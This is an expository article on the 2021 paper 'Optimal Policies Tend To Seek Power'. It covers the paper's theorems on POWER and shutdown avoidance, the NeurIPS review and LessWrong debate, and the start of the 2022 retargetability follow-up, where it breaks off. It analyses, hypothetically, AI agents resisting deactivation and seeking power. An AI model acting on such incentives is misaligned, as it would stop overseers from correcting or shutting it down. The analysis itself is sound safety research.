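# Theorems that optimal policies seek power: their NeurIPS reviews and later citations

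## What the 2021 theorems say

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that its designers attach to outcomes. Since 2008, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued, mostly informally, that a very capable agent would try to stay switched on and gather resources almost regardless of what it was rewarded for. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this claim. It shows that in certain idealised environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which in many of these environments includes avoiding shutdown. The paper was published at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and its lead author, Alexander Turner, was then at Oregon State University.

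### The dispute over instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Stephen Omohundro made an early case for it in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Turner and his co-authors quote Nick Bostrom's 2012 formulation, in which attaining certain things raises the chance of reaching a goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so a broad spectrum of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Money is an everyday example. Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case, in which an agent given the job of proving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics) turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware.

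Staying on is another such means. A machine built to prove theorems can't prove any once someone switches it off. So if the thesis holds, an agent has a reason to resist being switched off even if it has nothing like a fear of death.

Critics reply that people who worry about power-seeking AI are attributing human psychology to machines, and that a reinforcement-learning agent need not have the human instinct for power. For this view, Turner and colleagues cite Melanie Mitchell, Steven Pinker, and Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, who wrote "Don't Fear the Terminator" in 2019.

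Whether designers can prevent power-seeking by leaving out a drive for power depends on where power-seeking comes from. If it follows from the structure of the problem, leaving out the drive changes nothing, because the best plan for most goals would involve gaining power anyway. The 2021 paper studies this question in a mathematical model made up of states, moves between states, and numerical rewards. Its agents have no instincts and follow whichever plan scores best. The model also doesn't include resources as a special ingredient, unlike an earlier formal treatment by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016).

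### Environments, rewards and optimal policies

The theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives each time step it spends there.

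A simple example is a world with five states: a start, a junction, and three terminal states, A, B and C, which the agent can never leave. From the start, the action *left* leads to A, and the action *right* leads to the junction, where the agent can go to B or C. A can be read as shutdown, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that reading.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible under a given reward function. Reward that arrives t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so a low γ favors early reward. Suppose each step at A gives a reward of 2, each step at B gives 3, each step at C gives 1, and the start and the junction give none. With γ = 1/2, going left to A is worth 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2. Going right to B takes one step longer and is worth 3 × (1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1.5, so left is optimal.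 With γ = 0.9, left is worth 18 and right is worth 24.3, so right is optimal.

As γ approaches 1, these totals grow without limit, so for that case the paper also compares policies by their long-run average reward per step. This average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on the reward it collects along the way.

Turner and colleagues restate this in a form that makes their proofs much easier. For a policy starting from a given state, they list the discounted time it spends in each state. This list is the policy's "visit distribution" (definition 3.3), and the policy's value is the sum of each entry times that state's reward. The lists depend only on the environment and the policy, so the agent's options at a state are a finite set of lists, and the reward function only determines which one is best. In the five-state world, the start has three lists (for policies that end in A, B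 or C), the junction has two, and A has one.

Some lists are never the unique best for any reward function. For example, if the agent can idle in either of two states, alternating between them never earns more reward than idling in the better one. In the paper's terms, these lists are "dominated", and they can mostly be left out of the proofs.

### POWER

The paper borrows its notion of power from philosophy, where one prominent account treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In an MDP, the optimal value of a state, V, measures how well an agent could do at one goal if it started from there. Averaging V over many reward functions gives a measure of how useful the state is for goals in general, and after two corrections this becomes POWER (definition 5.2):

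POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

- E is the average over reward functions R, drawn from some distribution. The distribution stands for an observer's uncertainty about the agent's objective, and its rewards must stay within finite bounds so that the average exists.
- The term R(s) is the reward for being in s at the outset. The agent has no control over that, so the formula takes it away.
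- The discount weights on all later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ undoes this and turns a total into a weighted average per step. Without the factor, the measure would tend to blow up as γ approaches 1.

In the five-state world, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in A gets A's reward forever, so the POWER of A is the mean of one such number, 1/2. An agent at the junction goes to the better of B and C. The larger of two independent uniform numbers falls below x with probability x², so its mean, and the junction's POWER, is 2/3. Both values hold for average reward and, in this world, at every other discount rate. At the start, the agent can choose any of the three terminal states, and the POWER there is 3/4 with average reward.

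An action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has at least as much POWER on average (definition 5.6). Going right therefore seeks more POWER than going left (2/3 against 1/2). The definition is purely comparative, with no threshold above which an action counts as power-seeking. An agent that merely declines to enter A is seeking POWER relative to one that enters.

Two of the paper's side results help show what POWER tracks. A state has the highest possible POWER if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there (proposition 5.4). If the agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards (proposition 5.5). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is 0.01. So a move that a patient agent can immediately reverse hardly changes its POWER.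 Large changes come from moves it can't easily reverse, and the clearest example is entering a terminal state.

Information-theoretic empowerment was already a formal measure of how strongly an agent's actions can influence what it will observe n steps later. Turner and colleagues object that n is arbitrary. In one of their small examples, the result depends on whether n is odd or even. In another, empowerment gives two states equal scores although one clearly allows more control over the agent's future path.

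POWER also depends on an arbitrary choice, the distribution over reward functions. If the distribution always puts a reward of 1 on A and 0 everywhere else, A has POWER 1 and the junction has POWER 0. The same distribution makes left optimal with certainty, so which action is optimal also depends on this choice. A critic could fairly object that the whole result depends on the choice of prior. The paper uses orbits to address this objection.

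### What "most reward functions" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that result from permuting which states get which rewards (definition 6.4 gives the version for distributions). Take the values 1, 2 and 3 and hand them to A, B and C in every possible way. With average reward the start and the junction don't matter, and the outcome is:

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Reward at C | Best place to end up | Optimal first action |
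|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | C | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | B | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | C | right |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | B | right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | A | left |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | A | left |

Right is optimal in four cases out of six. The paper's orbits permute rewards over all the states, here five, so five different values give 120 arrangements. Right is optimal in 80 of them, the same proportion. This two-thirds is the share of arrangements in which right is optimal, whereas the junction's POWER, also 2/3, is the average reward the agent gets.

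The argument does not depend on the rewards being 1, 2 and 3. Left is strictly better whenever A has a higher reward than both B and C. Swapping the rewards of A and B then gives B the highest reward and makes right strictly better. Swapping again restores the original, so two different reward functions can never turn into the same one, and each case for left has its own partner for right. Swapping A and C instead gives each case for left another partner, this time with C highest. B and C cannot both be strictly highest, so the two sets of partners do not overlap, and every orbit has at least two cases for right for each case for left. With 99 terminal states behind the junction, the same argument gives a ratio of at least 99 to one.

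Definition 6.5 turns this comparison into the paper's meaning of "most". The statement "right is optimal over left for most reward functions" holds if, in every orbit, the members that strictly favour right are at least as numerous as the members that strictly favour left. That differs from the ordinary sense of the word in ways that are easy to miss:

- An even split is enough. If every state pays the same, both actions are always optimal and the statement is trivially true. When right also offers some extra option that is sometimes the unique best, the paper proves in addition that the reverse statement fails, so in at least some cases the majority is a real one.
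- The general theorems stop at "at least as many". Turner and colleagues ask in their discussion whether an environment with a million suitable swaps has stronger incentives than an environment with one, and leave the question open. The 2022 follow-up returns to it.
- Each member of an orbit counts once. A footnote concedes that some members may be likelier than others in practice.

The assumption to watch when applying the result is that all shufflings of one pattern of rewards count equally. The inequality holds inside every orbit, so there is no need to decide how likely one pattern is relative to another. But engineers don't write reward functions by shuffling. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but says it may still be hard to pick out the members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. That seems plausible, but the theorems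 don't address it.

### Keeping options open

Swapping A and B worked because the right-hand side of the world contains a copy of the left-hand side. In the general results, one set of visit distributions contains a copy of another if some relabelling that swaps states in pairs and leaves the rest unchanged turns every list in the smaller set into a list in the larger one.

Proposition 6.6 applies this to states. If the options at a state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at a state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most reward distributions, at every discount rate. Proposition 6.9 applies it to actions. Suppose the options that remain after going right contain a copy of the options that remain after going left. Then, again at every discount rate:

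- right tends to seek more POWER than left, provided that the agent can't return to the starting point after going left;
- right tends to be optimal over left, provided that the agent can get to the states on either side only by choosing left or right at this point.

The provisos ensure that the relabelling changes nothing else. The proof then repeats the swap argument. If a reward function makes left strictly optimal, its relabelled version makes right strictly optimal, and no two reward functions have the same relabelled version.

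This condition is demanding because a copy has to match step for step. The five-state world doesn't meet it, because left reaches A in one step while right takes two steps to reach B, so no relabelling turns one list into the other. The timing mattered in the earlier calculation with γ = 1/2, where an impatient agent chose A's reward of 2 over B's 3. If a corridor state is added between the start and A, swapping the corridor with the junction and A with B matches everything on the left to a counterpart on the right. Right is then optimal over left for most reward functions, however patient the agent is.

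In the paper's running example, POWER registers finer differences than a count of reachable states. On the left side, the agent can move back and forth between two states but can idle in only one of them. The right side has the same number of reachable states, but the agent can idle in both. With uniform rewards, a terminal state has POWER 1/2 and the idling states on the right have POWER 2/3. The idling state on the left has POWER (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 7/12 when γ = 1. This is lower than on the right because, when the neighbouring state gives more reward, the agent can collect that reward only every other step.

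Turner and colleagues also suggest the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase immediately strictly reduces what the robot can do later, so optimal policies would tend to avoid it. But Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries that propositions 6.6 and 6.9 require as hard to satisfy, and a real room would rarely have them exactly.

### Average reward and theorem 6.13

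Moving to average reward removes the timing problem. A policy is now represented by the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, called its recurrent state distribution, or RSD (definition 6.10). In the five-state world, the possible RSDs from the start state are "always in A", "always in B" and "always in C".

Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs that the agent can bring about from a given state. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller, and the non-dominated RSDs outside both sets must share no states with the RSDs in either set. If both conditions hold, then for most reward functions, average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

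The proof starts with a reward function for which an RSD in the smaller set is optimal and none in the larger set is. It then relabels the states that the two sets use and leaves all other states unchanged.

- The winner's copy in the larger set now earns exactly what the winner earned before.
- Every RSD in the smaller set now earns what its copy used to earn, which was less.
- RSDs outside the two sets share no states with them, so their earnings stay as they were and they still can't beat the old best.
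- Members of the larger set with no counterpart may now earn more than anything else. If so, the larger set wins anyway.

So the relabelled reward function favours the larger set. To prove the claim for "most" reward functions, it is enough to find one relabelling that reverses every unfavourable case (lemma E.16 in the paper's appendix). If outside RSDs could include the relabelled states, the exchange might make one of them optimal, and the argument would fail.

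The five-state world passes this test without an added corridor. The larger set is B and C, the smaller set is A, and nothing lies outside these two sets. Turner and colleagues say many environments common in reinforcement learning also pass it, because they tend to have regular layouts. In their example, a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, and its long-run behaviours divide into three matching sets, one per room.

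Proposition 6.12 gives the corresponding result for POWER. With average reward, a state's POWER depends only on which RSDs are available from it, and a state whose RSDs contain a copy of another state's non-dominated RSDs tends to have at least as much POWER. Since POWER changes continuously with the discount rate (lemma 5.3), an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper does not extend its optimality result to discount rates near 1 in this way and leaves that to future work.

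Theorem 6.13 concerns where optimal policies end up, and by itself it doesn't determine which action they take first. But if two actions lead to separate sets of RSDs and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends both to maximize average reward and to seek POWER. The authors expect such choices to be fairly common wherever some actions are irreversible.

### Why shutdown comes out as something to avoid

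The paper's best-known consequence is corollary 6.14, which concerns 1-cycles, states where the agent can stay indefinitely. If the agent can reach at least two 1-cycles with certainty, then for most reward functions, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one. The proof takes the larger set in theorem 6.13 to be everything except the chosen state, and exchanges that state with another 1-cycle. The two sets cover everything, so the condition about separate states holds automatically. The result needs very little symmetry, which is why the authors can claim that it applies widely.

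The corollary covers harmless states as well as shutdown. For example, average-optimal robots tend not to idle forever on a given spot in the middle of a room, though they may well pass over it. Shutdown differs because MDPs often represent it as a terminal state. An agent that enters it can't leave for another 1-cycle, so a policy that ends up in a different one must avoid shutdown entirely.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, without its usual score. In the position they draw, if Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him and he ends in a "game over" state, while the other directions leave thousands of long-run behaviours open. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore make it average-optimal not to go left, even though hardly any of them resemble the real score.

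The counts depend on how the modeller defines the states. If shutdown has three terminal states, one for each place where a robot might power down, and the running robot has only one state to settle in, theorem 6.13 favours shutdown. The usual conclusion, that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown, rests on the argument that rich environments offer many more ways to carry on than to stop. This is true of Pac-Man, but it depends on the environment and how it is described, so someone has to check it in each case.

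### Where the results stop

Optimal policies do not necessarily seek POWER, and appendix B of the paper gives a counterexample. At one state the agent can take action N or NE. With independent uniform rewards and in the limit as γ approaches 1, N leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and NE to a state with POWER 2/3. Yet N is optimal with probability 1/3 and NE with probability 2/3. Turner kept the example, with the same numbers, in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

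In one layout that reproduces these numbers, N leads to X and NE leads to Y. From X the agent can move on to Y, and from Y to Z, with no way back, and it can stay in any of the three. X has more POWER because it leaves three places to settle instead of two. But going to X is optimal only when X itself is the best of the three, which happens one time in three. When Y or Z is best, going through X delays the agent by a step. POWER rises with how good the best outcomes are on average, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best. The two measures disagree here because the options overlap, but they agree at a fork with separate branches and the required symmetry.

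Other limits are in the assumptions, and the authors state most of them openly:

- The agent sees the full state of its environment. Most real tasks are only partly observable.
- The environment has to have the right symmetries. Irregular randomness in its dynamics can spoil the exact match that theorem 6.13 requires, and the paper has no result for sets of options that are merely almost similar.
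- The policies are optimal. Learned policies in large environments rarely are, even when they outperform humans.

Because POWER is defined using optimal policies, it counts outcomes that an agent is very unlikely to learn to reach. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, for example, but nobody would say that a person has the power to win the lottery. Appendix C of the paper gives a formal case in which an agent faces an astronomical number of actions at each step. One region has two terminal states, each reachable through only one of those actions. A learner is extremely unlikely to reach them in any reasonable span of time, but POWER still counts them. The appendix also defines a variant of POWER relative to the best policies the agent knows. With uniform rewards, this variant gives the start of that environment a value of 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that knows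 how to reach three of the five terminal states, and 5/6 for one that can reach all five. The main theorems use the original definition.

The paper's discussion of human control claims more than its theorems prove. Turner and colleagues write that "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible," but their proofs concern a single agent that tends not to end up in a terminal state. The model includes no separate human with their own goals, and the authors say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers others. They also conjecture that, for γ near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

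The paper acknowledges the largest gap, which is between optimal policies and trained systems. Its authors expect the key conclusions to generalise because reinforcement learning aims to push learned policies towards optimality, but they caution that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, start from the same gap, noting that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for their reward.

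## The 2021 review, the spotlight and the first public objections

Turner and his co-authors posted the first draft of the paper on arXiv, a public archive for research papers, on 3 December 2019. The seventh version, dated 1 June 2021, is marked "Under review". NeurIPS accepted the paper later that year as a spotlight, a grade above the ordinary poster that goes to a small share of accepted papers. Before the decision, Turner was arguing over the June draft with readers on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk discuss research.

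### Review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS ran its reviewing through OpenReview, a website that also publishes the reviews of accepted papers. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2021), reviewers had from 21 June to 16 July to write their reviews. As soon as they received their papers, they had to log in, check for conflicts of interest and make sure the papers fell within their expertise. Anyone who felt unqualified to judge a paper had to immediately tell the area chair overseeing its review. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to read. According to the guidelines, a few had bid deceptively in past years, and NeurIPS would request an ethics investigation if it suspected someone of doing so to influence the outcome.

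The conference's web page for the paper by Turner and colleagues lists the keywords "Theory" and "Reinforcement Learning and Planning". Neither refers to safety, although the abstract opens with the dispute over power-seeking agents. The keywords are weak evidence of how the conference saw the paper, since authors usually choose them. The page also has the label "Poster", which is compatible with a spotlight because spotlight papers had posters too. This account lacks the reviewers' scores and comments, the authors' replies and the reason for the decision because the paper's OpenReview record was not available.

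### From neutral distributions to most reward functions

The early drafts dealt with deterministic MDPs, in which an action always leads to the same next state, and made stronger assumptions about rewards. *tasp ep 3 optimal policies tend to seek power*, a podcast episode about the paper, reproduces the abstract of one intermediate draft, whose results hold for "a class of neutral reward function distributions". Roughly, neutral means that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, so all states are equally likely to have high reward. Such a result describes what to expect from an agent whose goal is completely unknown, so an engineer who has just written the reward function could reasonably ignore it.

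Turner later recalled looking for a way past this assumption, on and off, for half a year without success. The answer was in his existing proofs, where he had relabelled the states to compare two sets of options under neutral rewards. The same relabelling works on any single reward function, which is the exchange argument behind orbits. This also partly answered an earlier reader's complaint that POWER treated instrumental convergence as a black box and left open which features of an environment produce it. Turner had agreed with the complaint, and by the June draft he suspected that symmetries were most of the explanation.

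One claim became weaker over the same period. In the second version, from January 2020, Turner and his co-authors interpreted a theorem as showing that farsighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources. In the June 2021 draft, they only conjectured this.

The abstract changed again between June and publication:

| | June 2021 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| The other side | researchers who "are skeptical" | researchers who "point out" something |
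| What the theory clarifies | "this debate" | "this discussion" |
| What the main claim counts | "most prior beliefs one might have about the agent's reward function" | "most reward functions" |
| When larger sets of terminal states win | when the discount rate is close enough to 1 | when the agent maximizes average reward |

The first two changes are matters of tone, but they bring the abstract closer to the paper's argument. The theorems are compatible with the sceptics' point about human-like instincts, so Turner and colleagues had no need to argue against it. In the published abstract, they accept the point and then describe what they prove about optimal policies.

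The change from "prior beliefs" to "reward functions" matters more. The two are mathematically close, because both versions of the paper define "most" by shuffling a probability distribution over reward functions, and a known reward function is a distribution that puts all its weight on that function. But people don't form their beliefs by shuffling distributions, and the June abstract described what "one should expect" of optimal policies given most prior beliefs, which sounds like advice to a person with actual beliefs.

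Rohin Shah, a co-author, illustrated the difficulty in a draft summary for his newsletter. A shopper can go to a small store that sells books and video games, or to a supermarket that sells food, plants, tools and much else. If books are matched with food and games with plants, every set of tastes that favours the store has a counterpart that favours the supermarket. But if you know that the shopper loves books and cares little about food, the matching doesn't help you predict where they will go. Shah conceded that the same could well be true of the goals people specify in practice. The phrase "most reward functions" is open to the same objection, but at least it doesn't imply what anyone should believe.

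The change in the last row of the table weakened the paper's claim. The June draft was about Blackwell optimal policies, which stay optimal at every discount rate close enough to 1. The published paper is about policies that maximize average reward, which is a weaker requirement. In the five-state world, left leads straight to A, and right leads through a junction to B or C. If A and B each give a reward of 2 per step, C gives 1, and the start and the junction give none, then left and right are equally good under average reward. A Blackwell optimal policy must go left, because it reaches A one step sooner than it could reach B, and that extra step of reward counts at any discount rate below 1.

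The June draft also stated that if one set of outcomes is strictly more likely to be optimal in the limit, the same holds at discount rates near 1. The accepted version leaves that step to future work and keeps only the corresponding claim about POWER. Turner wrote on the forum that the Blackwell version is true but takes a little more work, so he seems to have narrowed the claim without losing confidence in it.

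Another edit instead relaxed a condition in proposition 6.9, the result about keeping options open. For the claims about both POWER and optimality, the June draft required that the agent can reach the states on either side only through the fork. The accepted version keeps that condition only for optimality and requires less for POWER.

### Which environments do the theorems cover?

The longest public criticism came from a LessWrong reader who reported spending more than 40 hours on the paper and its earlier drafts. The reader counted about 19 non-trivial definitions, many of which built on one another. The reader also objected that the paper never gave a simple description of the environments to which the abstract's main claim applies, or explained why those environments were worth proving things about.

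Another forum member thought the conditions were easy enough to state in terms of one action's options fitting inside another's. This reader also thought the average-reward results covered an intuitive class of environments, one that captured many situations in which people worry about power. Both readers agreed that the paper itself did not state the conditions this way.

The condition was easy to get wrong, as Shah's newsletter summary shows. His draft said, in effect, that optimal policies tend to choose the action that leads to more options, except when an action leaves the agent where it is. The critic replied that this exception was too narrow, and Shah then produced a counterexample to his draft. In the counterexample, the agent starts at S and can step to Z and back, or step to A and then to B, with no way back. It can also stay in any of the four states.

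Going to Z keeps everything reachable, while going to A leaves only A and B. Yet with average reward, going to A is optimal whenever A or B has the highest reward, which happens in half of all the ways to assign four different rewards. Going to Z is optimal only when Z has the highest reward, which happens in a quarter of them. Shah changed the summary to say that the two actions must lead to separate parts of the environment. The theorems had always required something like this, but a co-author writing in plain English had left it out. I think that omission supports the critic's complaint better than the count of definitions does.

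### The one-way street

The critic's own counterexample is a row of states in which the agent can never move back. With five states, for example, the agent can stay in any of the first four or move to the next one. The fifth is terminal and represents shutdown.

When the five rewards all differ and the agent maximizes average reward, staying in a state is optimal only if no state the agent can reach from there has a higher reward. The table gives the share of reward arrangements that favour each action, and the POWER of the state each action leads to, for rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

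| Current state | Staying is optimal | Moving on is optimal | POWER after staying | POWER after moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Staying always seeks more POWER, but in the first three states, most reward functions make it optimal to give up POWER and move a step closer to shutdown. The critic accepted that a theorem need not cover every environment, but it was hard to tell from the June draft which condition this environment violated.

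Turner replied that the example supported him. Each of the five states is the best place to stop in a fifth of the arrangements, so in four-fifths of them the agent stops short of shutdown, as corollary 6.14 implies. Both are right, because the corollary is about where the agent finally settles, while the critic was asking what it does next. Whether an agent would resist a particular step towards shutdown is the critic's question, and the corollary applies to it only when that step leads directly into the terminal state.

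When pressed on which condition was violated, Turner said that the long-run behaviours available after the two actions must form separate sets. On the street, these sets overlap because an agent that stays for now can still go anywhere an agent that moves on can.

The June draft already warned that "care is needed" when reasoning from where agents end up to what they do first, and it gave its own counterexample in an appendix. But it didn't state the condition plainly, and Turner agreed that this needed fixing. The accepted version states it plainly, using the image of a fork in the road. That meets the objection, although readers still have to check the condition for each choice they care about. Turner had similarly cautioned, in his own account of the draft, that "most objectives seek power" is a claim about one situation and doesn't imply that most objectives seek power in most situations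 in the same environment.

### Random ghosts and breakable vases

Turner defended the scope of the theorems mainly with four examples: Pac-Man, Tic-Tac-Toe against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a robot in a room with a vase, and SafeLife, a test environment in which an agent can irreversibly destroy patterns of green cells. He called these sufficient support for speculating that most relevant environments have the right symmetries, but the critic challenged two of them.

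In the Pac-Man argument, going left means immediate death, and most reward functions favour some other outcome. If one ghost moves at random, going left still leads with certainty to one particular "game over" state. But the description of a state includes where the ghosts are, so every other plan leads in the long run to a spread of probabilities over many states. Relabelling states cannot turn a certain outcome into a spread of probabilities, so the larger set of options no longer contains a copy of the smaller one, and neither theorem 6.13 nor corollary 6.14 applies. It would be odd if a randomly moving ghost made survival less useful, so this is probably a limit of the proof technique, but the result still depends on a detail most people would call irrelevant. The accepted version acknowledges this limit but does not remove it.

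The exchange about the vase was longer and more confused. The June draft said that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase, because breaking it strictly reduces the available options. The critic objected that most reward functions are either indifferent to the vase or favor breaking it. For every reward function that favors an intact vase, swapping the two conditions produces another that favors a broken one. Turner first called this factually wrong, then conceded that he had underspecified his claim, which was that most optimal agents will not break the vase immediately. The critic doubted that version too, and the two never agreed on it.

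Turner seems to be right on the narrower claim, at least in a simple setting, and the critic's own swap shows why. Suppose a robot can move around in the same way whether or not the vase is intact, can break it now or later, and has a reward function that makes breaking it now strictly best. The swap exchanges the reward of each intact state with that of the matching broken state. The previously best plan now has an exact copy in which the vase stays whole, and this copy earns as much as the original did. Plans that break the vase now earn only what their intact counterparts earned before, which was less. So the swap pairs each reward function that favors breaking the vase now with a distinct one that favors waiting.

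That makes waiting optimal for at least half of every orbit, at any discount rate, but it has little bearing on whether the vase ends up broken. With average reward and no ties, the vase is broken in the best place to settle for exactly half of the arrangements, which was the critic's original point. The accepted version states only that breaking the vase *immediately* reduces the robot's options, in line with what Turner had conceded.

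The discussion added qualifications to two of the four examples, and Turner said that seeing SafeLife as an example took a bit of squinting. Tic-Tac-Toe against a fixed opponent is the cleanest example. Four examples, mostly games, are enough to show that some environments meet the conditions, but they are weak evidence for a claim about most environments that matter.

### What counts as a state, and which goals are likely

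An older objection in the same debate concerns POWER itself. If each state includes a log of every action the agent has taken, the agent's practical situation doesn't change, but no state can recur and each action opens a new branch. An agent that has been switched off can still have its ineffective "actions" logged, so it has as many distinct futures as one that is running. If each of these states gets an independent reward from the same distribution, all of them have equal POWER, and the incentive to avoid shutdown disappears. The theorems cover only finite sets of states, and an endless log would need infinitely many, but a log that runs for a fixed number of steps causes much the same problem.

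One can reply that hardly anybody cares about a log of button presses made by a dead machine. I find that convincing, but it requires deciding which goals are plausible, and the orbit construction was attractive because it avoided that decision. The accepted paper doesn't settle the matter.

Turner did have an argument about plausible goals, which he published on the forum alongside the June draft. Someone might hope that simple reward functions are safe and that only contrived ones lead to power-seeking. Suppose the probability of a reward function falls by half for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. Take any program for a reward function that doesn't favour power-seeking in a given situation, and add code that finds the right relabelling and applies it. The result is a program for a reward function that does favour power-seeking, and it is only somewhat longer. If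 the extra code takes k bits, then

P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^(−k) × P(not power-seeking).

This guarantee is very weak: with k = 20, it ensures the power-seeking side only about a millionth of the other side's probability. Turner thought the true figure was far higher, because the bound uses a single relabelling and ignores every other way to write a power-seeking reward function. He first claimed that k doesn't depend on the environment. A later correction withdrew this because the added code needs a description of the environment to search for the relabelling, and the length of that description adds to k. The bound is therefore weaker in more complex environments, which are the ones where people worry about power-seeking.

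Turner himself raised a more practical difficulty. Engineers often compute reward from a few features of a state, such as a robot's distance from its target. The shuffled versions of such a reward function may not be expressible in terms of those features. Then some of the reward functions in the orbit for which power-seeking is optimal are ones the engineer could not have written, even by mistake.

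### The warning about citing the paper

The critic thought people should probably not use the paper in outreach, even if a leading conference accepted it, and should not cite it as a formal proof of a core argument for AI risk. The critic also said it doesn't formalise the whole instrumental convergence thesis, which covers several useful means, including resources. On the critic's reading, the paper's results dealt only with self-preservation.

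Turner strongly disagreed with nearly all of the critic's first comment, or thought it attacked things he had not claimed. He still agreed with the critic's warning that people shouldn't cite the paper as such a proof, but he thought there was no longer any need to say so. He said the advice had been useful a year earlier, when this was "a very different paper". He had since hedged it, he said, more carefully than most other work he could recall, and he wasn't interested in hedging further unless someone found a specific, blatant oversight. The critic was worried because an influential sceptic of AI-risk arguments had apparently taken an earlier draft to be a formalisation of instrumental convergence. Turner answered that he had since talked to that person about the newer results and their limits.

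On self-preservation, the other forum member who had defended the paper's scope noted that the paper explicitly presents power-seeking as one instance of the thesis. That is fair, and the results on POWER and on keeping options open cover more than survival, though they don't extend to resources.

The paper does contain the hedges Turner had in mind, and the caution about superintelligent agents was already in the June draft. But that draft also includes the claim that the results suggest optimal policies for real-world environments tend to seek real-world power. The accepted version kept the sentence about agents that would generally stop people from deactivating them, with "Blackwell optimal" changed to "average-optimal". It also kept the title, which the critic had singled out as likely to mislead. Readers who go past the abstract will find the limits stated fairly, but the warning was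 mainly about those who don't, and the changes made before publication helped them much less.

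## The 2022 follow-up and its review

The 2021 theorems assume a finite, fully observable environment and an optimal policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli try to drop these assumptions. They also ask whether a million suitable swaps create a stronger incentive than one, which the first paper left open.

The exchange argument behind the 2021 proofs uses optimality only to guarantee that the choice moves when the rewards move. Many other ways of choosing have this property, which Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability.

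### Retargetability

In the definition, the parameter θ is the setting that the decision depends on, such as a reward function, a utility function or a single number, and Θ is the set of allowed settings. A and B are two sets of outcomes. f(A | θ) is the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A when its setting is θ, and f(B | θ) is the corresponding probability for B. A permutation φ turns one setting θ into another, written φ·θ. If θ is a utility function, φ reshuffles which outcome has which utility. As before, the orbit of θ is the set of all settings that such reshuffling can produce.

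In the simple version (definition 3.3), a procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ satisfies the following for every θ:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φ·θ) < f(B | φ·θ).

The stronger version (definition 3.5) requires n permutations for each orbit. They must meet three conditions for every setting in the orbit that favours A:

1. Each of the n permutations turns it into a setting that favours B.
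2. Each resulting setting belongs to Θ.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

In a small example from the paper, settings are numbered 1 to 6, and the procedure picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns the only setting that favours A into one that favours B. Each swap gives a different setting, so n = 5.

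The second condition helps with Turner's earlier worry about rewards that engineers compute from a few features. In the new definition, Θ can be limited to the reward functions that the features allow, and the permutations can shuffle the feature weights instead of the rewards of individual states.

A procedure that picks A whatever its setting is not retargetable, since no permutation can change its choice. But a procedure that ignores its setting and picks at random among three outcomes, two of them in B, is retargetable, because it never favours A and so never needs redirecting. The definition therefore includes agents that nobody can steer, as long as they already lean towards B, despite what the name implies.

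### From retargetability to a tendency

The proof of the main result, theorem 3.6, is a counting argument. Within any orbit, the first permutation maps the settings that strictly favour A to equally many new settings, because a permutation never sends two different settings to the same place. By the first two conditions, all of these new settings are allowed and favour B. Each of the remaining permutations, up to the nth, produces another batch of the same size, and by the third condition the batches do not overlap. The orbit therefore has at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. When n = 1, the third condition holds automatically, and the count gives the result for the simple definition (proposition 3.4).

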